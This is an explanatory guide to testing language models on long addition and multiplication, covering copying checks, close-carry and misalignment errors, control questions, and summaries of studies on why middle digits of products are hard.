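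Most large models should pass the copying tasks easily. A product of two 20-digit numbers has at most 40 digits, and the models in Guo and colleagues' test copied random strings of up to 3,000 letters almost perfectly. If a current large model fails to copy 40 random digits, the tester should suspect the prompt, the output limit or the scoring program before the model. Real failures are more likely with small models, numbers with long repeated stretches, and written working that runs to thousands of tokens.

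Passing the copying level doesn't guarantee that a model reads the operands correctly when it multiplies. A model can copy by matching context, one token after another, without ever using the number as a quantity. The tester should therefore also check wrong answers at later levels for copying errors:

- **No working.** Recalculate the answer with two neighbouring digits of an operand swapped, or with one digit missing or doubled. An exact match with the model's answer, as with 4792 × 386, points to a misread operand.
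- **Written working.** Compare the operands in the first line with the question, each intermediate result with its next appearance, and the last result with the final answer.
- **Tool use.** Compare the numbers in the call with those in the question, and the tool's output with the answer.

When copying itself fails, the wrong replies usually suggest what to try next:

| Reply | Possible cause | Next step |
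|---|---|---|
| Correct digits with added words or spaces | Format | Change the prompt or the scoring program |
| Stops partway | Output limit, or the model lost its place | Check the token log and raise the limit |
| Leaves out or adds a block | Ambiguous matches | Retest with random digits of the same length |
| Continues until the limit | The model can't tell where to stop | Retest with shorter runs of the same digit |
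| Wrong or swapped digits in a short random number | Misreading | Retest with spaces or commas between groups of digits |

Splitting a long list of numbers across lines can improve accuracy. Sun and colleagues put a line break after every 16 numbers and tested nine models on ten tasks, such as finding the largest number. Average accuracy rose from about 52% to 70%, though the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did worse. They did not test whether line breaks improved copying. The layout, like the wording, should be the same at every level of the series.

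If no layout works, the tester should limit the later levels to lengths the model can copy. Results at greater lengths still show how often the model gets the right answer, but a wrong answer there is weak evidence of a fault in calculation. If only repeated digits cause trouble, the tester can label the questions with long repeated stretches and score them separately instead of shortening all the questions.

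Copying still matters when the model can use tools. When Sun and colleagues let a model write code for their ten tasks, line breaks in the input still raised average accuracy from 78.9% to 84.5%. For long lists in practice, Haque and colleagues recommend keeping the data in a separate file and having the model write code that loads it. If the numbers have to appear in the code, an ordinary program can check their count and checksum (a short value computed from all the digits) against those of the original list.

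## Addition: carries and alignment

Adding 4,728 and 1,275 on paper takes four column sums, starting with the units:

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out | Close carry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 8 + 5 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Tens | 2 + 7 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Hundreds | 7 + 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Thousands | 4 + 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | No |

The answer is 6,003. The tens and hundreds are close carries because each column totals 10, and a total of 9 would carry nothing. If the carry from the units were missed, both columns would total 9 and the answer would be 5,993. The units column is safer because it totals 13, and 12 or 14 would still carry.

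A model that writes from the left has to produce the first digit, 5 or 6, before any of the others. The next column is often enough to determine which is correct. A column whose digits add up to 8 or less never carries, one whose digits add up to 10 or more always carries, and one whose digits add up to 9 carries only if the column to its right does. In this sum both the hundreds digits and the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on the units. With 1,271 in place of 1,275, the answer is 5,999.

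The carry out of a column depends on the columns to its right only when the column's two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten in random numbers. Looking at one column is therefore enough to determine 90% of carries, and looking at two is enough for 99%. A model can score well on random sums without being able to follow a carry along a chain of columns.

Close carries are about twice as common as digit pairs that add up to 9. Those pairs (10% of all pairs) always produce a close carry. Pairs that add up to 8 (9%) produce one when a carry comes in, and pairs that add up to 10 (9%) produce one when no carry comes in. Since about half of all columns receive a carry, about 19% of columns are close carries.

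### How long sums go wrong

In February 2026, Bie and colleagues published a detailed count of the errors that models make on long sums. They gave each model 10,000 sums, 100 at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Each sum added two random numbers of equal length, and the prompt asked for just the answer. Six models had no tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also took the test with code execution. Scoring was lenient, and any run of digits that matched the sum counted as correct. The paper doesn't report reasoning settings, so some models may have used hidden working, and the scores don't clearly belong to either the no-working or the written-working condition.

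All six models without tools fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Bie and colleagues then wrote a program to sort the wrong answers, most of which were misalignments or close-carry errors.

In a misalignment, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. For example, the sum of 472,816 and 127,539 is 600,355. If the second number slips one place to the right, the model in effect adds 4,728,160 and 127,539, and its answer starts with 485569. If it slips three places, the answer starts with 472943. The program tries every shift of up to ten places in either direction and checks whether the first six digits of the model's answer match those of the shifted sum. It doesn't require a longer match because one wrong digit tends to lead to others. The 20 shifts give at most 20 six-digit beginnings out of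 about a million, so a random answer would match about 0.002% of the time. The program can't detect a misalignment this way in an answer with fewer than six digits.

To find close-carry errors, the program compares the answer with the correct sum digit by digit from the left and stops at the first wrong digit. If that digit is one too small and the column to its right totals 10, including any carry into that column, the model missed a carry. If the digit is one too large and the column to its right totals 9, the model carried when it shouldn't have. For 4,728 + 1,275, the answer 5,993 counts as a close-carry error. The answer 6,103 does not, because its hundreds digit is one too large but the tens total 10. A digit that was off by one for an unrelated reason would fit this rule only about one time in ten. In the real errors, these two patterns were far more common than any other.

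The program also labels an answer a runaway if it is at least 50% longer than the correct sum. Some models wrote thousands of digits. The categories rarely overlap: 8,081 answers fitted only misalignment, 9,347 only a close carry, and 543 both.

| Model (no tools) | Digits per token | Errors explained by misalignment or a close carry | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
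| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Either direction |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. The percentages are shares of each model's wrong answers, so a high figure doesn't mean the model was often wrong. Most of the errors occurred with long numbers, so the percentages may not hold for sums of five or ten digits.

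With code execution, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, because it usually ran a short Python script. It still made some errors because it either didn't run code or miscopied the result.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. More recent figures come from Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, published in August, but they combine addition with many other tasks from *Number Cookbook*. Exact-match scores on shorter and longer numbers were as follows:

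| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

Ni mentions no tools and varied the reasoning setting only for Gemini 3. On the high setting, Gemini 3 used an average of 6,084 hidden tokens per question and lost almost no accuracy on longer numbers. On the minimal setting it used no hidden tokens, but its visible replies averaged 169 tokens, compared with 38 on the high setting, so it probably wrote out some of its working. These models came out before mid-2026, and the combined scores don't show whether they still misalign numbers or miss close carries, so anyone testing a newer model would need to classify its errors again.

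### Token grouping and misalignment

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. At three digits per token, a 30-digit number fills ten tokens, while a 31-digit number ends with a token that holds a single digit. Bie and colleagues found that misalignment rates for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 rose and fell every three digits. The three models with single-digit tokens did not show this pattern. The size of the usual shift also fits an explanation based on tokens, since it is three places in GPT-4o and one place in Gemini, which is one token in each model.

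But the models that use single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, perhaps because a 60-digit number then has 60 tokens to line up instead of 20 three-digit tokens. Longer tokens may help as long as they all hold the same number of digits.

This pattern can mislead a tester who tries only a few lengths. In a test at 10, 20, 30 and 40 digits, a model like GPT-5 could seem to recover at 30 because 30 is a multiple of three. It is better to test three neighbouring lengths, such as 30, 31 and 32, and report them separately. The tester should also record the length of the answer, because the sum of two random numbers of the same length has an extra digit about 60% of the time, which changes how the answer splits into tokens.

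### Are the errors independent?

Suppose a model gets every ordinary column right but makes an error at each close carry independently with probability *p*. It then gets all *n* close carries right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1% and a fifth of the columns are close carries, a 50-digit sum has about ten of them and the model gets it right about 90% of the time. A 100-digit sum has about 20, and accuracy falls to about 82%.

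A single score can't test this formula, because some value of *p* will fit any score. Bie and colleagues therefore looked at where the first error occurred. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and left out answers with other kinds of error. If the errors are independent, the model gets exactly *i* close carries right before its first error with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. The results for Gemma 3 27B matched this formula closely. Other models fitted less well, and several made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

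Since all these sums had 15 close carries, the experiment doesn't show whether *p* stays the same as numbers get longer. Two other studies suggest that error rates rise with length. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested addition on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*. The models had no tools but may have used hidden reasoning. Across addition and two other repetitive tasks, a constant error rate per step fitted none of the 19 accuracy curves. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short inputs, then fell much faster than a constant rate would produce. However, each prompt contained ten problems, so longer numbers also made the reply much longer, which may explain part of the fall.

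Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, allowed written working and usually gave each model 200 sums per length. They propose that small errors in how a model attends to the digits build up over the text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two parameters: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which the answer can go wrong. When *q* is 2, accuracy on numbers of length *c* is:

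1 − *e*^(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

With *r* = 0.0001, this gives 98% at 50 digits and 63% at 100. A constant error rate per digit that gave 98% at 50 digits would still give 96% at 100.

The formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy changed erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro used different methods for different lengths, so they wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the models to split each number into a list of digits and write down every step. With this prompt, the formula fitted all three models. If a model's accuracy jumps up and down as sums get longer, a good next test is to prescribe a method.

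To check whether *p* is constant, a tester can set aside misaligned and runaway answers, then calculate *p* at several lengths as 1 minus the *n*-th root of the score. A score of 90% on sums with 10 close carries gives a *p* of about 1%. If the same model scores 60% with 20 close carries, *p* has risen to about 2.5%, and the simple formula would overestimate the model's accuracy on longer sums.

### A noisy estimate of the carry

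In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why close carries are difficult. They define a column's carry potential as the sum of everything to its right, divided by the column's place value. For the thousands column in 4,728 + 1,275, the potential is (728 + 275) ÷ 1,000 = 1.003. Adding the scaled column sums, 9 ÷ 10 + 9 ÷ 100 + 13 ÷ 1,000, gives the same result. The correct carry is the potential rounded down, which is 1.

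In their account, the model has only a rough internal estimate of the potential, equal to the true value plus random noise, and it rounds this estimate down. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chances of a wrong carry in this sum are:

| Digit of the answer | Carry potential | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
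|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 1.003 | 1 | 48% |
| Hundreds | 1.03 | 1 | 27% |
| Tens | 1.3 | 1 | Almost 0% |

These probabilities only illustrate the formula, because the noise level of 0.05 comes from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, adding three 10-digit numbers. Adding two numbers may involve less noise.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 such sums with no working. They started each reply with the sum and an equals sign, so the model had to give the answer next. Errors were most common where the potential was close to a whole number and least common about halfway between two. The formula accounted for about 80% of the variation in the error rate. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed the same pattern, with noise levels of about 0.05 and 0.07, but the first and last digits of the answers did not follow it.

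The researchers also trained small programs to read the column sum and the carry potential from Qwen3-4B's internal state, then calculated each digit from the two readings. The calculated digit was right 86.7% of the time. Replacing the carry reading with the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing the column-sum reading with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%, so more of the errors came from the carry reading. In another experiment, they shifted the internal state in the direction that represents a larger or smaller carry. In the cases they examined, a small shift changed the digit when the potential was close to a whole number, but a larger shift was needed when it was not.

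In a sum of two numbers, a close carry is one where the potential is within 0.1 of 1, because the potential is between 0.9 and 1 if the column to the right totals 9, and between 1 and 1.1 if it totals 10. The independent-error formula gives all close carries the same *p*, but under the noise formula, a potential of 1.003 is much harder than one of 1.09. A tester can compare the two explanations by sorting close carries by how far the potential is from 1. If the error rate is the same at every distance, a constant *p* is the better description.

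### Adding several numbers

In sums of more than two numbers, carries can be larger than 1 and are harder to predict. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, tested three older open models, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers without intermediate steps. Accuracy fell steeply as the sums included more numbers. They propose that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column doesn't determine the carry.

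For two numbers, guessing is necessary only when the next column's digits add up to 9. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the hundreds must receive a carry. In 147 + 255, they add up to 9, and a model that ignores the units can't tell whether the answer starts with 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues checked this on five sets of 100 sums:

| Carries | Example | One column ahead is enough? |
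|---|---|---|
| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | Yes |
| From the units only, stopping at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | Yes |
| From the tens only | 252 + 163 = 415 | Yes |
| From the units, through the tens, to the hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | No |
| None, but the tens digits add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | No |

Mistral and Gemma usually got the first digit right in the sets where one column was enough, but often got it wrong in the other two sets. Llama 3, which writes three digits per token, had the same difficulty with carries between tokens. In six-digit sums, it handled a carry into the thousands that started in the hundreds, as in 111,721 + 111,435, but often failed when the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

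Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with this limit would get the first digit of a two-number sum right 97.4% of the time, close to the 94.6% to 98.0% they measured. But their calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. Two digits add up to 9 in 10% of cases, so a model that guessed at random in those cases would score 95%. Three of the four measured scores are higher, so the models probably did somewhat better than guessing at random.

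The limit matters more as the number of operands grows. Adding three numbers can produce a carry of up to 2, so looking only one column ahead leaves the carry uncertain when that column's digit sum ends in 8 or 9, which happens 20% of the time. With four numbers, the carry is also uncertain when the sum ends in 7, which raises the share to 30%. Random guessing in these cases would give first-digit scores of 90% for three numbers and 85% for four.

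Noise could produce almost the same failures without any fixed limit. The next column contributes tenths to the carry potential and the one after it contributes hundredths, so noise of 0.05 would hide much of the contribution from columns beyond the next one. Wen, Zhu and colleagues found that noise in Qwen3-4B rose from 0.05 with three numbers to 0.12 with four and 0.25 with five. At 0.25, the formula gives an error rate of about 5% even when the potential is exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Neither study tested a large model, so the limit may not apply to leading models.

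### Control questions

Control questions change one feature of a sum at a time, so a tester can see which feature causes the errors. These examples use short numbers for clarity, but a real test would use numbers long enough that the model starts to fail.

| Control | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No carries, none close | 4321 + 1254 | 5575 |
| Three carries, none close | 4738 + 1586 | 6324 |
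| One close carry | 4728 + 1375 | 6103 |
| Two close carries in a row | 4728 + 1275 | 6003 |
| Three close carries, nothing carried | 4728 + 1271 | 5999 |
| Unequal lengths | 4728 + 75 | 4803 |
| Unequal lengths, padded with zeros | 4728 + 0075 | 4803 |
| Digits separated by spaces | 4 7 2 8 + 1 2 7 5 | 6 0 0 3 |

If a model copies the numbers correctly but fails on sums without carries, it is probably misaligning the digits. If it handles ordinary carries and fails only when a column total is close to 10, it is probably estimating carries instead of working them out column by column. The number of carries alone is a poor guide to difficulty. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) includes a "hard carry" set in which every column produces the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999. That sum has three carries, but its column totals are 18, 19 and 19, so none is close to 10.

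A program can build a sum with a chosen number of close carries by working from right to left. For each column, it picks a total of 9 or 10 if the carry should be close and another total otherwise. It subtracts the incoming carry, picks two digits that add up to the remainder, and passes on any new carry. The leftmost digits must not be zero. A tester can then separate the effect of close carries from that of length by comparing 40-digit sums that have 0, 5, 10 and 20 close carries.

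The program should also produce sums with long runs of columns whose digits add up to 9, because random sums almost never contain them. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an AI agent write addition circuits directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. All ten resulting versions, tested without working on 100 random sums at each length up to 30 digits, got every sum right. But the agent reported that the circuits could fail on a run of five to eight such columns. A run of five occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so the random test would probably miss the fault.

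Sums of unequal length need their own controls because the longer number's extra digits change both the layout and the tokens. In Liu and Low's 2023 test, GPT-4 did far worse when one number was half as long as the other. Padding the shorter number with zeros makes the lengths equal without changing its value. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) uses a similar control for tiny models trained on two-digit sums. It first writes the same small numbers in a three-digit layout, then introduces real three-digit numbers, with and without carries. A model that fails at the first change has trouble with the layout, since that change adds no larger numbers or new carries.

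Spaces between digits stop the tokenizer from grouping them. If spaces help a model with three-digit tokens mainly at lengths that are not multiples of three, token grouping is the likely cause of its errors. Spaces may also help in other ways. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), a small model trained to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps got 89% right with spaces and 1% without them. The remaining errors were almost always off by one. Separate tests are needed to find out whether carry noise explains wrong products in large models. The small model was trained on spaced digits from the start, but a finished model may have seen few of them and could do worse with spaces. The tester should ask the same sums with and without spaces and accept answers in either format.

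## Multiplication: partial products and middle digits

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, one multiplies 47 by 6 to get 282 and 47 by 80 to get 3,760, then adds these partial products to get 4,042. This takes four one-digit products: 7 × 6, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 4 × 8. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers this way takes *n*² one-digit products, because each digit of one number must be multiplied by each digit of the other.

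One can also collect the one-digit products by column, which shows more clearly where the work lies. For 4729 × 386, it goes like this:

| Column | One-digit products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 9 × 6 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| Tens | 2 × 6, 9 × 8 | 84 | 5 | 89 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7 × 6, 2 × 8, 9 × 3 | 85 | 8 | 93 | 3 |
| Thousands | 4 × 6, 7 × 8, 2 × 3 | 86 | 9 | 95 | 5 |
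| Ten thousands | 4 × 8, 7 × 3 | 53 | 9 | 62 | 2 |
| Hundred thousands | 4 × 3 | 12 | 6 | 18 | 8 |
| Millions | None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In long multiplication, the middle columns combine the most digit products, and the difference between the middle and outer columns grows with longer numbers. For two four-digit numbers, the columns hold 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products. The carries are also larger than in addition, where adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1. In 9999 × 9999, the middle column produces a carry of 35.

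The digits at either end of the answer are easier to get. Rounding the factors to 4,700 and 390 gives 1,833,000, which has the right length and the right first two digits. The estimate fails only when the product is close to a point where the first digit changes. For example, rounding to 320 gives 102,400 for both 316 × 316 and 317 × 317, but the exact products are 99,856 and 100,489.

The last two digits of the product depend only on the last two digits of each factor, because everything further left adds a multiple of 100. For example, 29 × 86 is 2,494, which ends in 94, as 1,825,394 does. Neither this shortcut nor a rough estimate gives the middle digits. The thousands digit depends on nine of the twelve one-digit products, and an estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in 2,000 to determine it.

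### How small models go wrong without working

Bolton and colleagues tested five small open models on 16,991 products. The set includes all 8,991 pairs of factors with one or two digits, and 8,000 random pairs of up to three digits by four. The models had no tools and could generate at most ten new tokens, which left no room for written working.

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
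|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Short products make up more than half of the set, so the overall scores overstate how well the models multiply longer numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% of the products with one- and two-digit factors right, but only 26.5% of those with two three-digit factors.

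The model's wrong answers were usually close, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. When the tens digit was wrong, it still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7% of cases. For example, 47 × 86 is 4,042, and an answer of 4,022 would have the wrong tens digit but the correct parity. A random wrong digit has the correct parity only 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. The model seems to compute a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

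The effect was strong in only one model, though, and Llama and Gemma were at chance level. It also did not hold across the whole answer. For Qwen3.5-2B, 64% of errors in the ten-thousands column and 85% in the hundred-thousands column were off by one, which looks more like a wrong carry.

Bolton and colleagues also checked whether the noisy carry model of addition could explain the errors. On two-digit products, it fitted Qwen3.5-2B's results worse than a flat line. They suggest that errors in forming the partial products mix with errors in adding them, and that the carries vary too much. The models still did better on products without carries, but a program that looks for close carries, as in the addition level, won't explain many wrong answers on these products.

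It should be more useful when a model writes out its working, because the written steps include ordinary additions. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists errors in the working of two small models trained for the study on four-digit products, including mistakes at close carries, single wrong digits, and results that were off by a small amount.

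### Where strong models stand

In June 2026, sanand0 updated the seven-product test that had the faulty answer key. The products run from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, and each model tries each one five times. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. Qwen 3.7 Plus got 34, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 32, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. In May 2025, no model was marked right on the nine-digit product, but the faulty key makes that comparison unreliable.

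sanand0 calls the test an informal check, and it has clear limits. There are only seven different products, and most of the factors are digits in counting order, such as 1,234 × 5,678. The products have been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. The published summary also gives no tool or reasoning settings for the newer ones, though the models in the 2025 run did write out steps. o3-mini, for instance, replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766.

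A larger test from autumn 2026, which did not rely on familiar products, supports the same conclusion. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten language models 220 problems, 20 at each length. The problems were sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, and the models could write up to 32,768 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right. Their only errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, which suggests they were not using a calculator, since a calculator would have added those numbers exactly.

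Five open-weight models got between 149 and 199 of the 220 problems right. They failed mostly by running out of tokens on the long problems, so a higher limit might have raised their scores. Even a perfect score of 20 out of 20 at a given length is consistent with an error rate of up to 14%.

The limit is far lower when the model can't write out its working. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) gave GPT-5.2 no tools, told it to answer with only the integer, and tested every product in order of size. The model got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, then answered 10,314 to 127 × 82. The correct answer is 10,414, so only the middle digit was wrong. Adding the partial products 254 and 10,160 without carrying the 1 from the tens column would give this answer, though other mistakes could too.

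The zero-error horizon is Sato's term for the largest size up to which a model makes no errors. For GPT-5.2 it was 126. The horizon can distinguish models that have the same accuracy. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The horizon is less stable than accuracy, since a single error on a small product can lower it sharply. It also varies with the wording of the question. Across five prompts, the 14-billion-parameter version's horizon ranged from 26 to 43. A tester can use the horizon for short factors, where trying every product is feasible, and random samples for longer ones.

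Without working, newer models can multiply only slightly longer numbers than older models could. Baherwani and colleagues reported that the leading models of mid-2026 still could not compute five-digit products this way. A test of strong models therefore needs very different lengths in the two conditions, perhaps two to six digits without working and 20 or more with it.

### Measuring difficulty by more than length

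Two multiplications with factors of the same length can take different amounts of work. Multiplying 4729 × 386 needs twelve one-digit products, while 4009 × 306 needs only four, because the rest are zero. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* therefore measures difficulty by the arithmetic load, *C*, which is the total number of digits in both factors multiplied by the number of those digits that are not zero. For 47 × 36, *C* is 4 × 4 = 16. For the first two examples, *C* is 49 and 28. When two *n*-digit factors contain no zeros, *C* is 4*n*², or four times the number of one-digit products.

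The researchers fitted a curve of accuracy against *C* for each model. These are the loads at which the curve falls to 50% for questions written in numerals:

| Model | Load at 50% accuracy | Roughly equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51 | 3 to 4 digits each |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 3 to 4 digits each |
| GPT-5.4 | 69 | 4 digits each |
| Grok 4.20 | 70 | 4 digits each |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74 | 4 digits each |

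Accuracy falls steeply as the factors get longer: GPT-5.4's curve gives 99% for two three-digit factors without zeros, 68% for four digits and under 1% for five. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors up to a load of 100, and its accuracy began to drop only at about 360, or nearly ten digits per factor. But it used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, so it was probably writing out much more working, and its lead is weak evidence of how well it multiplies under equal conditions.

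*C* is a good summary for factors of similar length, but it can mislead when one factor is much shorter. A 16-digit number times a single digit has a load of 289 if there are no zeros, while two three-digit numbers have a load of 36. Yet GPT-4 did much better on the first kind in Liu and Low's test. The number of products in the fullest column is one for the 16-digit problem and three for the other, which matches that result. A program can record this number along with *C* and both lengths, and the tester can check which best predicts the model's errors.

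### Why is multiplication hard to learn?

An influential early answer was that models match sub-calculations they have seen in training instead of applying a general method. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) reached this conclusion in *Faith and Fate* after training GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products. The model answered new questions of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones, even when its training included written steps. The sub-calculations in questions it got right had appeared in the training data more often than those in questions it got wrong. Its training included no four-digit by two-digit products, and 82.3% of its correct answers to these had at least one error in the written steps.

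They also argued that errors would compound across steps and make such models fail on long problems. At the time, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplication problems right.

Later results weaken the first claim for larger models. Sato compared accuracy on short products with how often the numbers occurred in a large collection of web text. The correlation was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 0.04 for the largest, as one would expect if larger models relied less on memory. The evidence is indirect because the web text is only a stand-in for the models' training data.

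The argument about errors still holds, but how much it matters in practice depends on the error rate per step. Twenty products of 20-digit numbers contain 8,000 one-digit products. If the three models that got all twenty right worked this way, their rate of uncorrected errors is unlikely to be above about 0.04% per one-digit product. At that rate, errors would still become common with longer numbers.

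#### Easy first digits and hard last digits

Small models of the same period did not find the digits easy in the order that arithmetic would suggest. Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024), in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic*, measured how much probability Llama 2 and Mistral gave to the correct digits of a product without working. For two five-digit factors, these were the averages over ten problems:

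| Digit | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Last | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Last, given all the earlier digits | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The first digit of a product can depend on the whole calculation, while the last digit requires only one entry from the multiplication table. Gambardella and colleagues think the models got the first digit by rounding. In their main example, 592 × 392 = 232,064, a model could round the factors, calculate 600 × 400 = 240,000, and take the first digit, 2.

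The last digit is harder to explain, since supplying the earlier digits should not affect it. Gambardella and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state differs once it has written something wrong, and that it then keeps producing wrong digits. Losing track of the answer's length may also contribute. In the example, the most likely output in sixth place was the end of the answer rather than a digit. Giving the model the first five digits indicates its position in the answer. A tester who sees wrong last digits should therefore first check whether the answer has the right length.

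#### Why training stalls on the middle digits

More recently, researchers have trained tiny models from scratch, which lets them track which digits the models learn. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model on four-digit products, with the units written first. It soon learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the hundreds, but it never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. It ended up getting about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers, and a 12-layer model did no better.

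To get a middle digit right, the model has to bring together many one-digit products and the carry from all the columns before. Bai and colleagues found that standard training settled on a solution that never combined the distant digits, so its errors in the middle stopped shrinking. The same small model could do the task when they changed the training:

- **Removing written steps gradually.** The training examples at first included the partial products and running sums. For 12 × 34, these were 48, 360 and 408. The researchers then deleted a few tokens of working at each stage until only the question and answer were left. The model got 100% of new products right without writing anything down.
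- **Adding a second target.** The model also had to predict the total for each column, as in the "Total" column of the table for 4729 × 386. It never saw written steps, and it reached 99%.

The successful models show that the failure came from training, not from a lack of capacity. In the first of these models, the researchers found that early positions in the text stored products of digit pairs, which the model looked up when it wrote the answer. The model also represented even and odd digits as two separate groups. This fits the parity errors of Qwen3.5-2B, although nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

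*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, the study in which spaces between digits raised a small model's score from 1% to 89%, found the same order of learning, with the outermost digits learned first and the two middle ones last. The researchers think, but have not yet tested, that each space helps by giving the model a position where it can work out the next digit without also having to represent the last one. In a separate experiment, they tested whether the model uses carries by copying its internal state at one of these positions from one problem to another with a different carry. For the thousands digit, the answer changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases. This model had learned to use carries, so matching familiar pieces can't be the whole explanation in general.

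Zichao Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the need to combine distant digits comes from writing the problem on one line, not from multiplication itself. Wei arranged two binary numbers as a grid, pairing each digit of one with each digit of the other, so that every step of long multiplication involved only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of up to six binary digits and then multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits without error in the tests. Transformers given the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed when they had to repeat them.

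The result is weaker evidence about multiplication than it seems, because the grid given to the network already contains all the one-digit products. The network only has to line them up and add them, although this is the difficult part for small models. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a tiny model that wrote out its working for 983 × 43 got all six products right, from 900 × 40 = 36,000 down to 3 × 3 = 9. It then had to add them in one line and wrote 43,992 instead of 42,269.

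Mohsenvand's system also breaks the addition into small steps. An ordinary program lays the problem out on a sheet and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B three cells at a time, and the model supplies each digit, each carry and the next operation. There are only 2,446 possible views, so Mohsenvand could train and check the model on all of them. With the sheet, the model solved all 220 problems in the comparison, up from 23 on its own. The program tracks the position and chooses which cells to show, so the score reflects the program and model together, but it shows that a model needs to know little arithmetic if something else organises the steps.

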